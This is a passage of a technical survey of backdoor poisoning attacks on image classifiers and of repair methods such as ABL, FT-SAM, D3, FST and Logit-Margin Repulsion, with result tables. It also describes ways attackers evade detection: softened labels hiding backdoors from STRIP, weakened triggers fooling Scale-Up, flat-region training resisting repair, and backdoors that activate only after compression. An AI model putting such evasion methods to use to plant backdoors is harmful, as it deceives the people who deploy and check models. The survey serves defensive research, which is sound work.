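| Attack | CIFAR-10: poisoned images found | CIFAR-10: attack success | Traffic signs: poisoned images found | Traffic signs: attack success |
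|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 91.3% | 99.9% | 91.1% | 100.0% |
| Blended | 89.3% | 100.0% | 85.2% | 100.0% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 71.9% | 99.7% | 67.9% | 100.0% |
| Feature collision | 64.0% | 100.0% | 64.1% | 99.4% |
| Deep Backdoor Attack | 25.4% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 100.0% |

A backdoor can work very well even when the model doesn't fit the poisoned images early. On traffic signs, images poisoned by the Deep Backdoor Attack were rarer among the best-fitted tenth than chance would predict, yet the attack worked almost every time. On CIFAR-10 with only 2% of the images poisoned, the search found 2.3% of them, about what chance would give, and the attack succeeded 96.9% of the time.

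In some of the BadNets runs by Wu and colleagues, the loss on poisoned images fell no faster than the loss on clean ones, even though the trigger was an ordinary patch. They also found that networks fit poisoned images faster when the poisoning rate is higher or the trigger is stronger, so those runs may have used poisoning rates below the 10% that Guan and colleagues used.

### Using early fitting as a defence

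Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), the method that Li and colleagues built on their observation, trains a clean model on poisoned data. The defender needs the training set and control of the training process, but no clean reference data. A company that collects its training images from the internet could therefore use ABL, but someone who downloads a finished model could not.

Simply deleting the images with the lowest loss does not work well. Some poisoned images still have a high loss early on, and several attacks need only 50 or 100 of them. If the defender waits longer, many clean images have a low loss too. ABL therefore widens the gap. For the first 20 of 100 epochs it replaces the loss ℓ of each image with

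sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, with γ = 0.5.

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) trains as usual while an image's loss is above 0.5. If the loss falls below 0.5, ABL flips the sign of the loss, so training pushes it back up. The loss on clean images mostly stays near the threshold, while the loss on many poisoned images drops below it because the network learns them so quickly. ABL then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. For the remaining epochs, it minimises the loss on all other images and maximises the loss on this 1%, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target label.

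On CIFAR-10, ABL cut the average success rate of ten attacks from 97.7% to 7.7%. Average clean accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 83.6% for the undefended backdoored networks and 89.1% for a network trained on clean data. ABL did worst against the composite attack, which uses a combination of ordinary image content as its trigger and still succeeded 29.8% of the time. Attacks using blended images succeeded 16.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 24.6% on traffic signs. Li and colleagues suspect that such patterns are harder for networks to separate from natural ones.

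Even when half of the training set was poisoned, the 1% of images that ABL set aside was enough to reduce the success rate of a patch trigger from 100% to 5.0%. Against the Deep Backdoor Attack, however, Guan and colleagues found that ABL left a success rate of 42.2% on CIFAR-10 and reduced clean accuracy to 5.6%, which is worse than guessing. The images that ABL set aside were probably mostly clean, so the network unlearned the ordinary task.

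ABL's first stage is also relevant to the overfitting claim. Li and colleagues note that it resembles flooding, a technique meant to prevent overfitting by stopping the training loss from falling below a set level. Flooding also worked well for isolating poisoned images. But it helped expose the backdoor without preventing it, and ABL still needed its second stage to remove what the network had learned.

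### Confidence in the target label

Peng, Xiong and colleagues (2022) argue in *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack* that the usual poisoning method, which gives every triggered image the target label, makes the victim network overfit severely to the backdoor. Their evidence is that the network gives the target label a probability of almost 100% whenever the trigger is present. Several detectors check for such high confidence.

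Their attack relabels only some of the triggered images and leaves the true label on the rest. Let α be the probability that a clean classifier gives the target label for the original image, and β the probability that the attacker wants once the trigger is present. The attacker relabels the image with probability

p = (β − α) / (1 − α).

They set β to at most 0.6, since the target label only has to be the most likely one. If an image looks nothing like the target class, α is 0 and the attacker relabels it 60% of the time. If α is 0.5, relabelling it 20% of the time is enough.

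With one such trigger in the image, the average probability of the target label was about 50%. To make the attack more reliable, Peng and colleagues planted four triggers, each in 1% of the training images. With all four present, the attacks succeeded at least 94.3% of the time on four datasets. Clean accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of its level under the ordinary attack.

The softer labels hid the attack from STRIP, the detector that lays other images over the input. Peng and colleagues set STRIP to reject 1% of clean images. On traffic signs, 0.2% of images with an ordinary patch got past it, compared with 98.9% from the softened attack. The CIFAR-10 results don't show this effect, because 97.1% of images with the ordinary patch also got past STRIP. Many clean CIFAR-10 images produced very consistent predictions too, which forced the detection threshold too low. The softer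 labels were less effective against Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that turns any image into a given class and flags classes where an unusually small one works. On traffic signs, its anomaly score for the patch fell from 5.9 to 3.8, still well above the usual alarm threshold of 2.

These experiments show that a network can be less certain about a trigger, but not that the certainty was overfitting. In an ordinary attack, every training image with the trigger has the target label, so a probability near 100% is the correct prediction for the next such image. When the attacker relabels at most 60% of the images with the trigger, the network's estimate drops to about 50%. In both cases the network has learned roughly how often images with the trigger have the target label and applies that frequency to new images. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the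 ordinary attack used a single trigger in 4% of the images.

Zhang and colleagues softened labels differently. They trained on triggered images with a probability of 0.2 for the target label and spread the rest over the other classes, so that the target label was still the most likely. The patch attack still succeeded 100% of the time, although the trained network's confidence in the target label dropped from 99% to 68%. The backdoor also became harder to remove. After fine-pruning, which deletes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the network, the attack succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 3.7% without softening. A backdoor therefore does not need high confidence to work, and lowering the confidence can help the attacker.

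### The decision function around triggered images

A picture of a dog with a small sticker is still very close to other pictures of dogs. If the network had stored it as an exception, the attacker's label should cover only a small region around the picture, surrounded by inputs that get the correct label, and a little noise should be enough to restore the correct label. *Backdoor Smoothing* (Grosse, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested this prediction.

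They added random Gaussian noise of size σ to an image 250 times and recorded which class the network chose each time. If p_k is the share of noisy copies assigned to class k, their measure is the entropy

W_σ = −Σₖ p_k · log p_k.

If all 250 copies get the same label, W is 0. With natural logarithms, W is 0.50 if 200 copies get one label and 50 get another, and 2.30 if the labels are spread evenly over ten classes. A high W means the decision function is rough around the image.

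The result was the opposite of the prediction. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, W was much lower for images with a working trigger than for clean ones, especially at small noise levels. A similar pattern that the network had not seen in training did not have this effect. W was also lower for more successful backdoors, with a correlation between W and attack success of −0.77 over 17 cases on CIFAR-10 and −0.58 over 79 pairs of trigger and target class on Fashion-MNIST.

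Grosse and colleagues stopped training their CIFAR-10 networks early, at a clean accuracy of around 60%, because they worried that overfitting might itself affect smoothness. The backdoors in these underfitted networks still generally worked more than 99% of the time, although some networks failed to learn a smaller trigger.

Smoothness does not prove that somebody planted a backdoor. Grosse and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to compute patterns that forced a chosen label, including on networks trained only on clean data. These patterns made the decision function smooth, as planted triggers do, even though the networks had never seen them. A low W means that one feature outweighs everything else in the picture, whether or not somebody planted it. W is also a poor measure of trigger specificity, because weak noise leaves most of the trigger intact.

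### Triggers that are weaker or stronger than in training

In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied seven attacks with 13 kinds of trigger. They varied one property of each trigger, such as the opacity or size of a patch, the amplitude of stripes or the strength of a warp. For each kind, they trained one network per setting and tested every network on all the settings. The table shows some of the results for a square patch on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training images poisoned.

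| Opacity in training | Attack success at opacity 0.2 | At 0.4 | At 0.6 | At 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.3% | 19.5% | 22.9% | 25.9% |
| 0.3 | 89.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.6 | 11.1% | 91.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 1.0 | 9.9% | 15.7% | 84.4% | 100.0% |

A network that ignored the trigger would score about 10%. When the trigger patch had an opacity of 0.2 during training, the network barely learned the backdoor. A network trained at 0.3 responded to every stronger patch, while one trained at 1.0 did not respond to faint ones. Lin and colleagues call the response to stronger triggers generalisation and the failure on weaker ones overfitting.

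The full results suggest a simpler explanation for the failures. For networks trained at opacities from 0.5 to 1.0, the success rate passes 50% at close to half the training opacity: about 0.51 for a network trained at 1.0, 0.39 for one trained at 0.8 and 0.31 for one trained at 0.6. We would expect the decision boundary to fall there for a classifier trained only on images with no patch and images with a full patch. For a blended cartoon, the boundary falls at about two-thirds of the training opacity, so the trigger can be weakened less before it usually fails. In both cases, a wide range of triggers that were not in the training data also activate the backdoor. Flynn and colleagues found the same weakness in backdoors trained with strong triggers.

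Changing the trigger's size has a different effect. On photographs of faces, a network trained with a picture of a bomb 8 pixels wide gave the target label to 99.8% of images with that patch but only 34.1% of those with a 24-pixel version, close to the rate for images with no working trigger. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the small overlap between the two patches. The network had learned a pattern at a particular scale and place, which is a stricter form of trigger specificity. With warps, the success rate increased overall as the distortion grew, but it rose and fell periodically.

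An attacker can largely control which inputs trigger a backdoor through the training data. When Lin and colleagues mixed patches with opacities of 1.0 and 0.1 in one CIFAR-10 training set, the lowest attack success rate at any tested opacity was 92.8%. The best network trained at a single opacity had a lowest rate of only 10.6%. An attacker can also make a trigger more specific, as Nguyen and Tran did with their warps.

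A purification filter can succeed by weakening a trigger below the strength at which the network responds. An attacker who trains the network on triggers of mixed strengths lowers that threshold, so the filter has to remove more of the trigger and will probably damage more of the image.

Weaker triggers can also evade detectors. Lin and colleagues trained a model with a full-strength trigger, then attacked it with the trigger at 0.7 of that strength. The attack success rate fell only from 99.65% to 91.62%, but the Scale-Up detector's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62, where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing.

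### Orthogonality and linearity

Zhang and colleagues treat backdoor training as continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another and may forget the earlier ones. They treat the backdoor as the early task and ordinary classification as the later one. To test this, they trained a network on poisoned data for 10 epochs and then on clean data alone for 100, and the patch attack still succeeded 100% of the time.

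They explain this with an approximation that holds for very large networks. Let θ_b be the weights when the network has learned the backdoor, θ_c the weights after it has learned the clean task, and x_b an image with the trigger. Then

f(x_b, θ_c) ≈ f(x_b, θ_b) + ∇f(x_b, θ_b) · (θ_c − θ_b).

The last term is the effect of clean training on the triggered image. If training moves the weights at right angles to the gradient for that image, the term is zero and the backdoor is unchanged. The earlier example with three features is an extreme case, since training on clean inputs never changes the weight on x₃.

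**Orthogonality** measures how close a real network comes to this. Zhang and colleagues compute the average gradient of the loss over 1,024 clean images and over 1,024 triggered ones, then find the angle between the two gradients. A right angle means training on one kind of image has no immediate effect on the loss for the other. They count anything above about 70 degrees as orthogonal, following common practice for deep networks.

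**Linearity** is how closely the part of the network that carries the backdoor behaves like a linear function. To measure it, noise is added to the inputs of the 3% of neurons in each layer that contribute most on triggered images. The score is the R² of a straight line fitted to the change in their outputs, where 1 is a perfect fit. A high score means that a flat boundary inside the network can separate triggered images from clean ones.

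Orthogonality and linearity should predict which defences work. If the backdoor and the clean task use different weights, a defender can prune or unlearn the backdoor without harming the clean task. High orthogonality therefore makes the backdoor easier to remove, but it also protects it from plain fine-tuning on clean images. If the backdoor is linear, triggered images should form a separate group in the network's activations, which helps statistical detectors, and the backdoor should leave a simpler mark on the weights.

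The table shows eight of the attacks on CIFAR-10. NAD (neural attention distillation) is a repair method that trains the network to match the internal attention patterns of a cleaner copy.

| Trigger | Angle | Linearity | Attack success after fine-pruning | Attack success after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 78.8° | 0.99 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Blended | 72.6° | 1.00 | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 65.4° | 0.82 | 1.9% | 1.3% |
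| Instagram filter | 62.4° | 0.82 | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Faint learned noise (LIRA) | 72.8° | 1.00 | 60.4% | 100.0% |
| Stripes (SIG) | 72.2° | 0.77 | 79.1% | 96.5% |
| Reflection | 61.0° | 0.88 | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Composite | 43.0° | 0.68 | 91.3% | 93.9% |

The patch and the composite trigger fit the theory well. The composite trigger consists of natural features, so the network cannot learn separate weights for it. Even the best of the four repair methods Zhang and colleagues tested left it with a 52.4% success rate. Composite triggers also defeated SampDetox.

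Other rows do not fit this pattern. LIRA scores high on both properties but survives NAD completely, while the Instagram filter has a smaller angle and is easy to remove. Over the 13 attacks with a reported angle, the rank correlation between the angle and the success rate after fine-pruning is only about −0.2, whereas it would be −1 if a larger angle always meant better removal.

Experiments that keep the trigger but change how the network learns it provide better evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to respond to a patch only on images from one class, keeping the true labels on patched images from other classes. The network then had to combine the patch with the ordinary features of that class. The angle fell from about 79 degrees to about 50. Fine-pruning left an attack success rate of 50.1% for one pair of classes, but only 7.2% and 9.1% for two other pairs. Softening the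 labels to 0.2 also reduced the angle, from 78.6 to 66.4 degrees, and made repair less effective. Raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 50% hardly changed the angle or the result of repair.

The evidence for linearity is weaker. Zhang and colleagues trained 30 clean and 30 backdoored networks for each of three triggers and tried to identify the backdoored ones from their weights. The detection score was 1.00 for patches, 0.84 for blended images and 0.62 for warps. Warps had the lowest linearity and the lowest score, but patches and blended images had quite different scores despite almost identical linearity.

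### What the evidence supports

Most backdoors work before the network has learned the clean task, and some work in networks that never learn it well. This is evidence against the idea that a network stores poisoned images as exceptions in leftover capacity. Capacity still matters in Manoj and Blum's sense, because the larger angles suggest that many backdoors use directions in which clean images have little effect on the weights. The composite attack shows that a backdoor can also use the same features as the clean task.

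Models do fit most standard attacks quickly and confidently, but that is a poor reason to call the attacks overfitted, since the learned rule works on new images. Such fitting is also not necessary for a backdoor, as the Deep Backdoor Attack and the softened labels show. Early stopping, a common remedy for overfitting, would be a bad defence against the 13 attacks that Zhang and colleagues timed, because it would lower clean accuracy and keep the backdoor. It might help more when poisoning is light, since longer training made the attack more successful in Cinà and colleagues' experiments with 5% poisoning.

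Trigger specificity has the most support, though the degree of specificity depends on the trigger and the training data. A trigger often fails if it is much fainter than in training, and sometimes if its size is different, but a stronger one usually works. A defender can exploit this by weakening the trigger in each input. This is less useful for model repair, because the attacker can keep using the trigger that the network learned.

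## Repairing the weights once: pruning, fine-tuning and D3

Most repairs use pruning, fine-tuning or both. The defender has the network's weights and a small set of correctly labelled clean images, but does not know the trigger or the target label.

### Choosing what to prune

A defender who had the trigger could find the right units directly. For each unit, the defender would compare its activation a on clean images with its activation on the same images with the trigger:

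TAC = average of [a(T(x)) − a(x)].

Units with a high trigger-activated change (TAC) carry the backdoor, so deleting them should remove it with little loss of clean accuracy. But measuring TAC requires triggered images, which real defenders don't have. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* that pruning methods therefore rely on substitutes for TAC, which often agree with it poorly.

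Fine-Pruning, from 2018, deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, then fine-tunes the network. This suits a backdoor that has its own neurons, like the one Gu and colleagues found in their traffic-sign network, but it can miss neurons that respond to both the trigger and ordinary features. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), from 2021, searches for the small changes to neurons that most increase the loss on clean images, then switches off the neurons most sensitive to those changes.

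*Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, a 10% poisoning rate and 2,500 clean images. The table shows the attack success rate after each repair. The low-frequency trigger is a smooth pattern, and the sample-specific trigger is a faint pattern that an autoencoder hides differently in each image.

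| Trigger | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-Pruning (both) | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.2% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Warp | 99.8% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Blended | 99.3% | 82.2% | 8.3% | 57.4% |
| Input-aware | 99.9% | 65.9% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| Low-frequency | 99.8% | 93.9% | 21.3% | 26.4% |
| Sample-specific | 98.5% | 90.0% | 20.3% | 16.2% |
| Clean-label | 99.7% | 10.8% | 78.7% | 0.2% |

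Pruning the inactive units removed almost none of these backdoors and lowered clean accuracy by 9 to 12 points. Fine-tuning alone failed on four of the seven. Pruning and then fine-tuning worked much better on those four, although pruning first made the clean-label backdoor harder to remove.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in place

Each training step moves the weights by an amount proportional to the gradient of the loss. A backdoored network already classifies clean images well, so its loss on them is low and the gradient is small. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the network backdoored with the blended trigger for 100 epochs, and the attack success rate fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. The weights of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer barely changed in size, and the neurons most involved in the backdoor changed no more than the others.

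This may explain why pruning helps. It lowered the blended network's clean accuracy from 93.4% to 81.3%, so fine-tuning started with a large loss, which would move the weights further.

Whether fine-tuning works can also depend on the poisoning rate. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found that it removed patch, blended and sample-specific backdoors from networks trained with at least 10% poisoning, but not from those trained with 5% or less. With 1% poisoning, the patch attack still succeeded 99.8% of the time after fine-tuning. In their plots of the network's internal features for the blended attack, triggered images formed a separate group at 10% poisoning but were mixed in with clean images of the target class at 1%. Retraining just the last layer can cut off the triggered images without hurting the target class only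 if they form a separate group.

The blended attack that defeated fine-tuning in the table used 10% poisoning, so a low poisoning rate is not the only cause of failure. Min and colleagues also tried larger training steps, up to three times the size that Zhu and colleagues used, which may explain their better results at 10%. Zhang and colleagues had found that the poisoning rate hardly affected repair, so its effect may depend on the repair method.

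### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

Zhu and colleagues propose FT-SAM, which makes fine-tuning move the weights that matter. They had noticed that neurons with a high TAC tend to have large weights. FT-SAM therefore looks for weights w that keep the clean loss low even after the worst small disturbance v:

minimise over w the largest value of L(w + v), with ‖v / |w|‖ ≤ ρ.

The division is entry by entry, so large weights may move further than small ones. Each training step has two parts. The first computes the gradient g = ∇L(w) and the approximate worst disturbance

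vᵢ = ρ · wᵢ² · gᵢ / ‖ |w| ⊙ g ‖.

If two weights have the same gradient but one weight is twice as large as the other, its disturbance is four times as large. The second step computes a new gradient at w + v and uses it to update w. The loss is higher at w + v than at w, so this gradient is also larger than the one in ordinary fine-tuning, especially for neurons tied to the backdoor.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 2.5% after FT-SAM, compared with 38.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, 21.7% after Fine-Pruning and 30.1% after ANP. FT-SAM's clean accuracy was 92.1%, slightly above the backdoored networks' 91.2%. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, FT-SAM's attack success rate was 1.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 56.4% to 52.2%.

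### Low loss on both clean and triggered images

Wei, Liu and Zha (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, looked at what lies between a backdoored network and its fine-tuned version. They fine-tuned networks on plentiful clean data, to rule out a shortage of images as the cause of failure. They then tested networks along the straight line through the two sets of weights,

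θ_t = θ_init + t·(θ_ft − θ_init),

where θ_init is the backdoored network and θ_ft the fine-tuned one. At t = 0 this gives the original, at t = 1 the fine-tuned network, and at t = 2 a network that has moved twice as far in the same direction.

At each point they measured the clean loss and the backdoor loss. The backdoor loss compares the network's answers on triggered images with the target label, so a low value means the attack works. They tested patch, warp, input-aware and sample-specific triggers. For every trigger except the patch, the clean loss fell between t = 0 and t = 1 while the backdoor loss stayed flat. Fine-tuning had moved the network between two places where both losses were low. Beyond t = 1, the backdoor loss rose sharply and the attack success rate dropped, with little increase in the clean loss.

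They explain the rise with a local approximation. If θ_init is a minimum of the backdoor loss L_bd, then near it

L_bd(θ_t) − L_bd(θ_init) ≈ (t²/2) · dᵀHd,

where d = θ_ft − θ_init and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how steeply the loss curves. The increase grows with t², so an increase of 0.1 at t = 1 becomes 0.4 at t = 2. The formula does not guarantee that the increase is large, because the loss may curve very little in the direction d. It also assumes that the backdoor loss has its own minimum at θ_init, whereas training minimised the combined loss on clean and poisoned images.

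### How D3 works

Their repair method, Distance-Driven Detoxification (D3), looks for a network as far as possible from the backdoored one that still classifies clean images well:

maximise the distance d(θ, θ_init), subject to L_clean(θ) ≤ ε.

This cannot be used as it stands, partly because a network that moved far in every weight would overfit to the few clean images and do worse on new ones. D3 therefore measures the distance only for selected weights, by default those of the last layer. In the CIFAR-10 network, this layer has 5,120 weights and turns 512 internal features into scores for ten classes. All other weights may still change, but the measure ignores how far they move.

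The network could also gain distance in a trivial way. Doubling every weight in a linear last layer would move it a long way but, apart from any constant offsets, leave the highest-scoring class the same. D3 prevents this by keeping the overall size of the layer fixed. The third difficulty is that a strict limit on the loss is expensive to enforce, so D3 charges a penalty for exceeding it. With W for the weights of the last layer and W₀ for their original values, the final problem is

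minimise −‖W − W₀‖ + λ·max(0, L_clean − ε), with ‖W‖ = ‖W₀‖.

Here ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Wei and colleagues use λ = 10 and ε = 0.1. For each batch of clean images, D3 computes the objective, takes an ordinary training step on the whole network, and rescales the last layer to its original size. While the clean loss is below 0.1, only distance affects the objective. Above 0.1, one more unit of distance offsets an increase of 0.1 in the clean loss.

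The limit on the loss guarantees less accuracy than Wei and colleagues state. They equate a loss below ε with an accuracy above exp(−ε), about 90% for ε = 0.1, but exp(−ε) is a lower bound on the average probability of the true label. A misclassified image can have a loss as low as 0.69, so an average loss of 0.1 guarantees an accuracy of about 86%, and only on the clean images used for the repair.

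The fixed size also determines where the last layer is heading. Expanding the square gives

‖W − W₀‖² = 2‖W₀‖² − 2⟨W, W₀⟩,

where ⟨W, W₀⟩ multiplies the two sets of weights entry by entry and adds the results. The furthest possible layer is −W₀, which reverses every original weight. The network cannot get there without changing its earlier layers too, because the old features would then favour the wrong classes. It has to learn features that suit the new last layer, and it does so from clean images alone. This is probably why moving one layer can disable a backdoor that runs through the whole network: nothing in the clean images requires the new features to preserve the trigger's effect.

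D3 removed backdoors whichever layer it moved, according to tests on ten layers in the supplement to *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*. Clean accuracy stayed highest when D3 moved one of the last few layers. It fell more when D3 moved a middle layer, probably because the middle layers extract features needed to classify ordinary images.

### What D3 achieves

The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning and 2,500 clean images. SAU (shared adversarial unlearning) computes perturbations that could stand in for the unknown trigger and trains the network to resist them.

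| Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning | FT-SAM | SAU | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 95.0% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Blended | 99.9% | 96.1% | 11.6% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Warp | 89.7% | 17.1% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Low-frequency | 99.3% | 78.4% | 6.9% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Input-aware | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Stripes (SIG) | 98.3% | 2.4% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Sample-specific | 97.9% | 74.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
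| **Average clean accuracy** | 91.0% | 92.1% | 92.5% | 89.9% | 91.9% |

D3 cut the success rate of every attack to 1.3% or less, and it kept two points more clean accuracy than SAU, its closest rival. FT-SAM did worse against the blended trigger than in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, where the attack success rate was 4.9%. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to a more visible overlay, with an opacity of 0.2 instead of 0.1.

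After repair with D3, attacks on German traffic signs succeeded 0.1% of the time on average. After FT-SAM, blended triggers still succeeded 68.7% of the time and sample-specific ones 40.1%. D3 also reduced the average success rate of "all-to-all" attacks on CIFAR-10, in which each class has a different target label, to 1.1%. Its results were weaker with a vision transformer, a larger kind of network, on Tiny ImageNet. The blended attack still succeeded 4.5% of the time and clean accuracy fell by about two points, even though the repair used twice the usual share of clean data.

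None of these tests report recovered accuracy. Wei and colleagues rank defences by clean accuracy, attack success rate and a combined score that Zhu and colleagues introduced, the defence effectiveness rating:

DER = [max(0, drop in attack success) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2.

DER does not measure how often a defence restores the true label of a triggered image, as the invented Defences A and B from the first section show. A lowers attack success by 94 points and clean accuracy by 4, while B lowers them by 91 and 1. Both have a DER of 0.95, although A restores the true label for only 52% of triggered images and B for 88%. For D3, the only evidence of recovery is indirect and comes from a plot in which triggered images rejoin the groups of their original classes.

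An attacker who expects repair can prepare for it by training the backdoored network to sit in a flat region, where the loss changes little as the weights move and H is therefore small. Wei and colleagues trained such networks. On the flattest of these, with a blended trigger, the attack success rate was 82.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, 91.9% after FT-SAM and 2.7% after D3. FT-SAM searches for flat regions, which may be why it does so poorly on a network that starts in one.

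D3's average results hide how much its protection against a single attack can depend on the setting λ. Increasing λ from 10 to 40 raised average clean accuracy over three attacks from 92.1% to 92.5%, but it also raised the blended attack's success rate from 0.2% to 23.4%. A defender who can measure only clean accuracy would prefer the worse setting. The supplement recommends values from 1 to 10 for simple tasks and from 10 to 100 for complex ones, so a defender with a complex task has to use values at which the backdoor may survive.

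### Feature shift tuning

Min and colleagues had published a very similar idea two years earlier. Their method, feature shift tuning (FST), replaces the last layer with random weights and then trains the whole network to minimise

L_clean + α·⟨W, W₀⟩, with ‖W‖ = ‖W₀‖.

By the identity above, a smaller ⟨W, W₀⟩ is equivalent to a greater distance from W₀, so D3 in its default form and FST push the last layer in the same direction. But D3 starts from the backdoored layer instead of a random one, ignores the clean loss below the limit ε, and weights distance differently. Wei and colleagues describe FST as a special case of their framework, which can also use other layers and measures of distance.

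FST needed only 1,000 clean images and 10 epochs on CIFAR-10. Across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate, with all rates at 5% or below, the average attack success rate after FST was 0.5% and clean accuracy was 93.1%. In the same comparison, the average attack success rate after a simplified version of FT-SAM was 22.1%.

### Logit-Margin Repulsion

D3 and FST change the network's weights without identifying the attacker's target class. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, identify that class first. They train a copy of the network to misclassify clean images until its accuracy is close to chance. This destroys much of the copy's ability to classify ordinary images but leaves the backdoor largely intact, so the copy starts to favour the target label. They suspect the class with the highest average log-probability, which was always the attacker's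 target in their tests.

Let c be the suspected class and z_j the network's raw score, or logit, for class j. For every clean image that does not belong to c, Logit-Margin Repulsion (LMR) adds the penalty

max(0, z_c − max_{j≠c} z_j + 3).

Suppose the suspected class scores 2 and the best other class scores 4. The penalty is 2 − 4 + 3 = 1, and it disappears once the gap reaches 3. A trigger works by raising z_c, so it must now raise z_c further for class c to win. During this phase, LMR omits the usual loss for images of class c but keeps it for all other classes. It also adds a smaller penalty when the true class does not beat its closest competitor by at least 0.5, to keep the other classes separated.

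In the second phase, LMR finds the internal features whose weights towards class c changed most in the first phase and prunes them, permanently disconnecting them from the last layer. It then fine-tunes on all clean images to restore accuracy on class c. The pruning is meant to stop fine-tuning from relearning the backdoor.

With clean data equal to 1% of the test set, LMR cut the average success rate of nine attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.8% to 0.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.6% to 95.0%. On ImageNet, it cut the average success rate of seven attacks from 94.2% to 0.7%. A larger margin worked better in a deliberately gentle repair with few images and small training steps. Ordinary fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 92.7%, adding the penalty on class c with a margin of 1 left 69.6%, and a margin of 10 left 4.8%.

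LMR also defends against backdoors that stay inactive until someone compresses the network. An attacker can set the weights so that rounding them to fewer bits, or pruning them to save memory, activates the backdoor. One such network responded to the trigger 0.4% of the time as delivered, so a defender who tested only the full-size network would miss the backdoor. After its user pruned half of the network, it responded 99.99% of the time. Applying Fine-Pruning before compression lowered that rate only to 83.0%, while LMR lowered it to 1.5%.

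LMR depends on identifying the right target class. An all-to-all attack has no single target label to push away, so the method as described has no obvious way to handle this kind of attack.

### The same repair against different attacks

Iwahana and colleagues compared nine repair methods, all on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, 10% poisoning and 5% clean data. Besides the methods described above, they tested CLP, which prunes channels with unusually large weights, and RNP and TSBD, which locate backdoor neurons by making the network unlearn clean data. Among the attacks, Trojan uses a patch designed to activate chosen neurons, and LIRA adds faint learned noise. The table shows attack success rates, with average clean accuracy in the last column. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded at least 98.8% of the time and average clean accuracy was 93.7%.

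| Repair | Patch | Trojan | Blended | Warp | Input-aware | LIRA | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 100% | 2.1% | 14.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 93.5% |
| CLP | 33.1% | 1.2% | 30.5% | 100% | 7.4% | 3.9% | 75.7% |
| ANP | 2.7% | 100% | 91.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| RNP | 6.9% | 99.9% | 89.1% | 87.8% | 1.3% | 91.0% | 93.6% |
| TSBD | 91.4% | 3.6% | 3.7% | 83.6% | 8.4% | 93.8% | 79.8% |
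| FT-SAM | 2.8% | 2.1% | 4.5% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 92.9% |
| SAU | 1.3% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 90.0% |
| FST | 100% | 80.3% | 36.2% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 19.9% | 93.4% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | 10.9% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 92.2% |

The five methods in the first rows, which try to locate backdoor neurons, each failed badly on at least one trigger, but the triggers differed between methods. Fine-Pruning removed the difficult LIRA trigger and left the ordinary patch intact, while ANP did the reverse. CLP cut the warped network's clean accuracy to 10.2%, about the level of guessing. No ranking of triggers from easy to hard fits these results, because each method relies on a different assumption about where the backdoor is.

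Iwahana and colleagues work with the features x̂ that enter the last layer. For each class k, they compute the shortest shift s_k that, added to the features of any clean image, makes the network choose k:

minimise ½‖s_k‖², with (w_k − w_j)·(x̂ᵢ + s_k) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j,

where w_j holds the last-layer weights for class j. Backdoor training makes the target class easy to reach, so its shift is unusually short. On CIFAR-10, the length for the target class was at least 2.35 standard deviations below the average over all classes, while the lowest value in a clean network was 1.48 below. They then fine-tune the network to give the true label even when they add this shift. In effect, they train against an estimate of the trigger's TAC without ever seeing the trigger.

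FT-SAM and SAU look reliable in the table, but FT-SAM did much worse on traffic signs. The patch attack still succeeded every time and the blended attack 60.8% of the time. Wei and colleagues independently found that FT-SAM failed against the blended attack on traffic signs. FST's poor result contradicts Min and colleagues, who reported that it reduced the patch attack's success rate to almost zero. D3 is not in the comparison, but its objective is so close to FST's that an independent test on these networks would be valuable.

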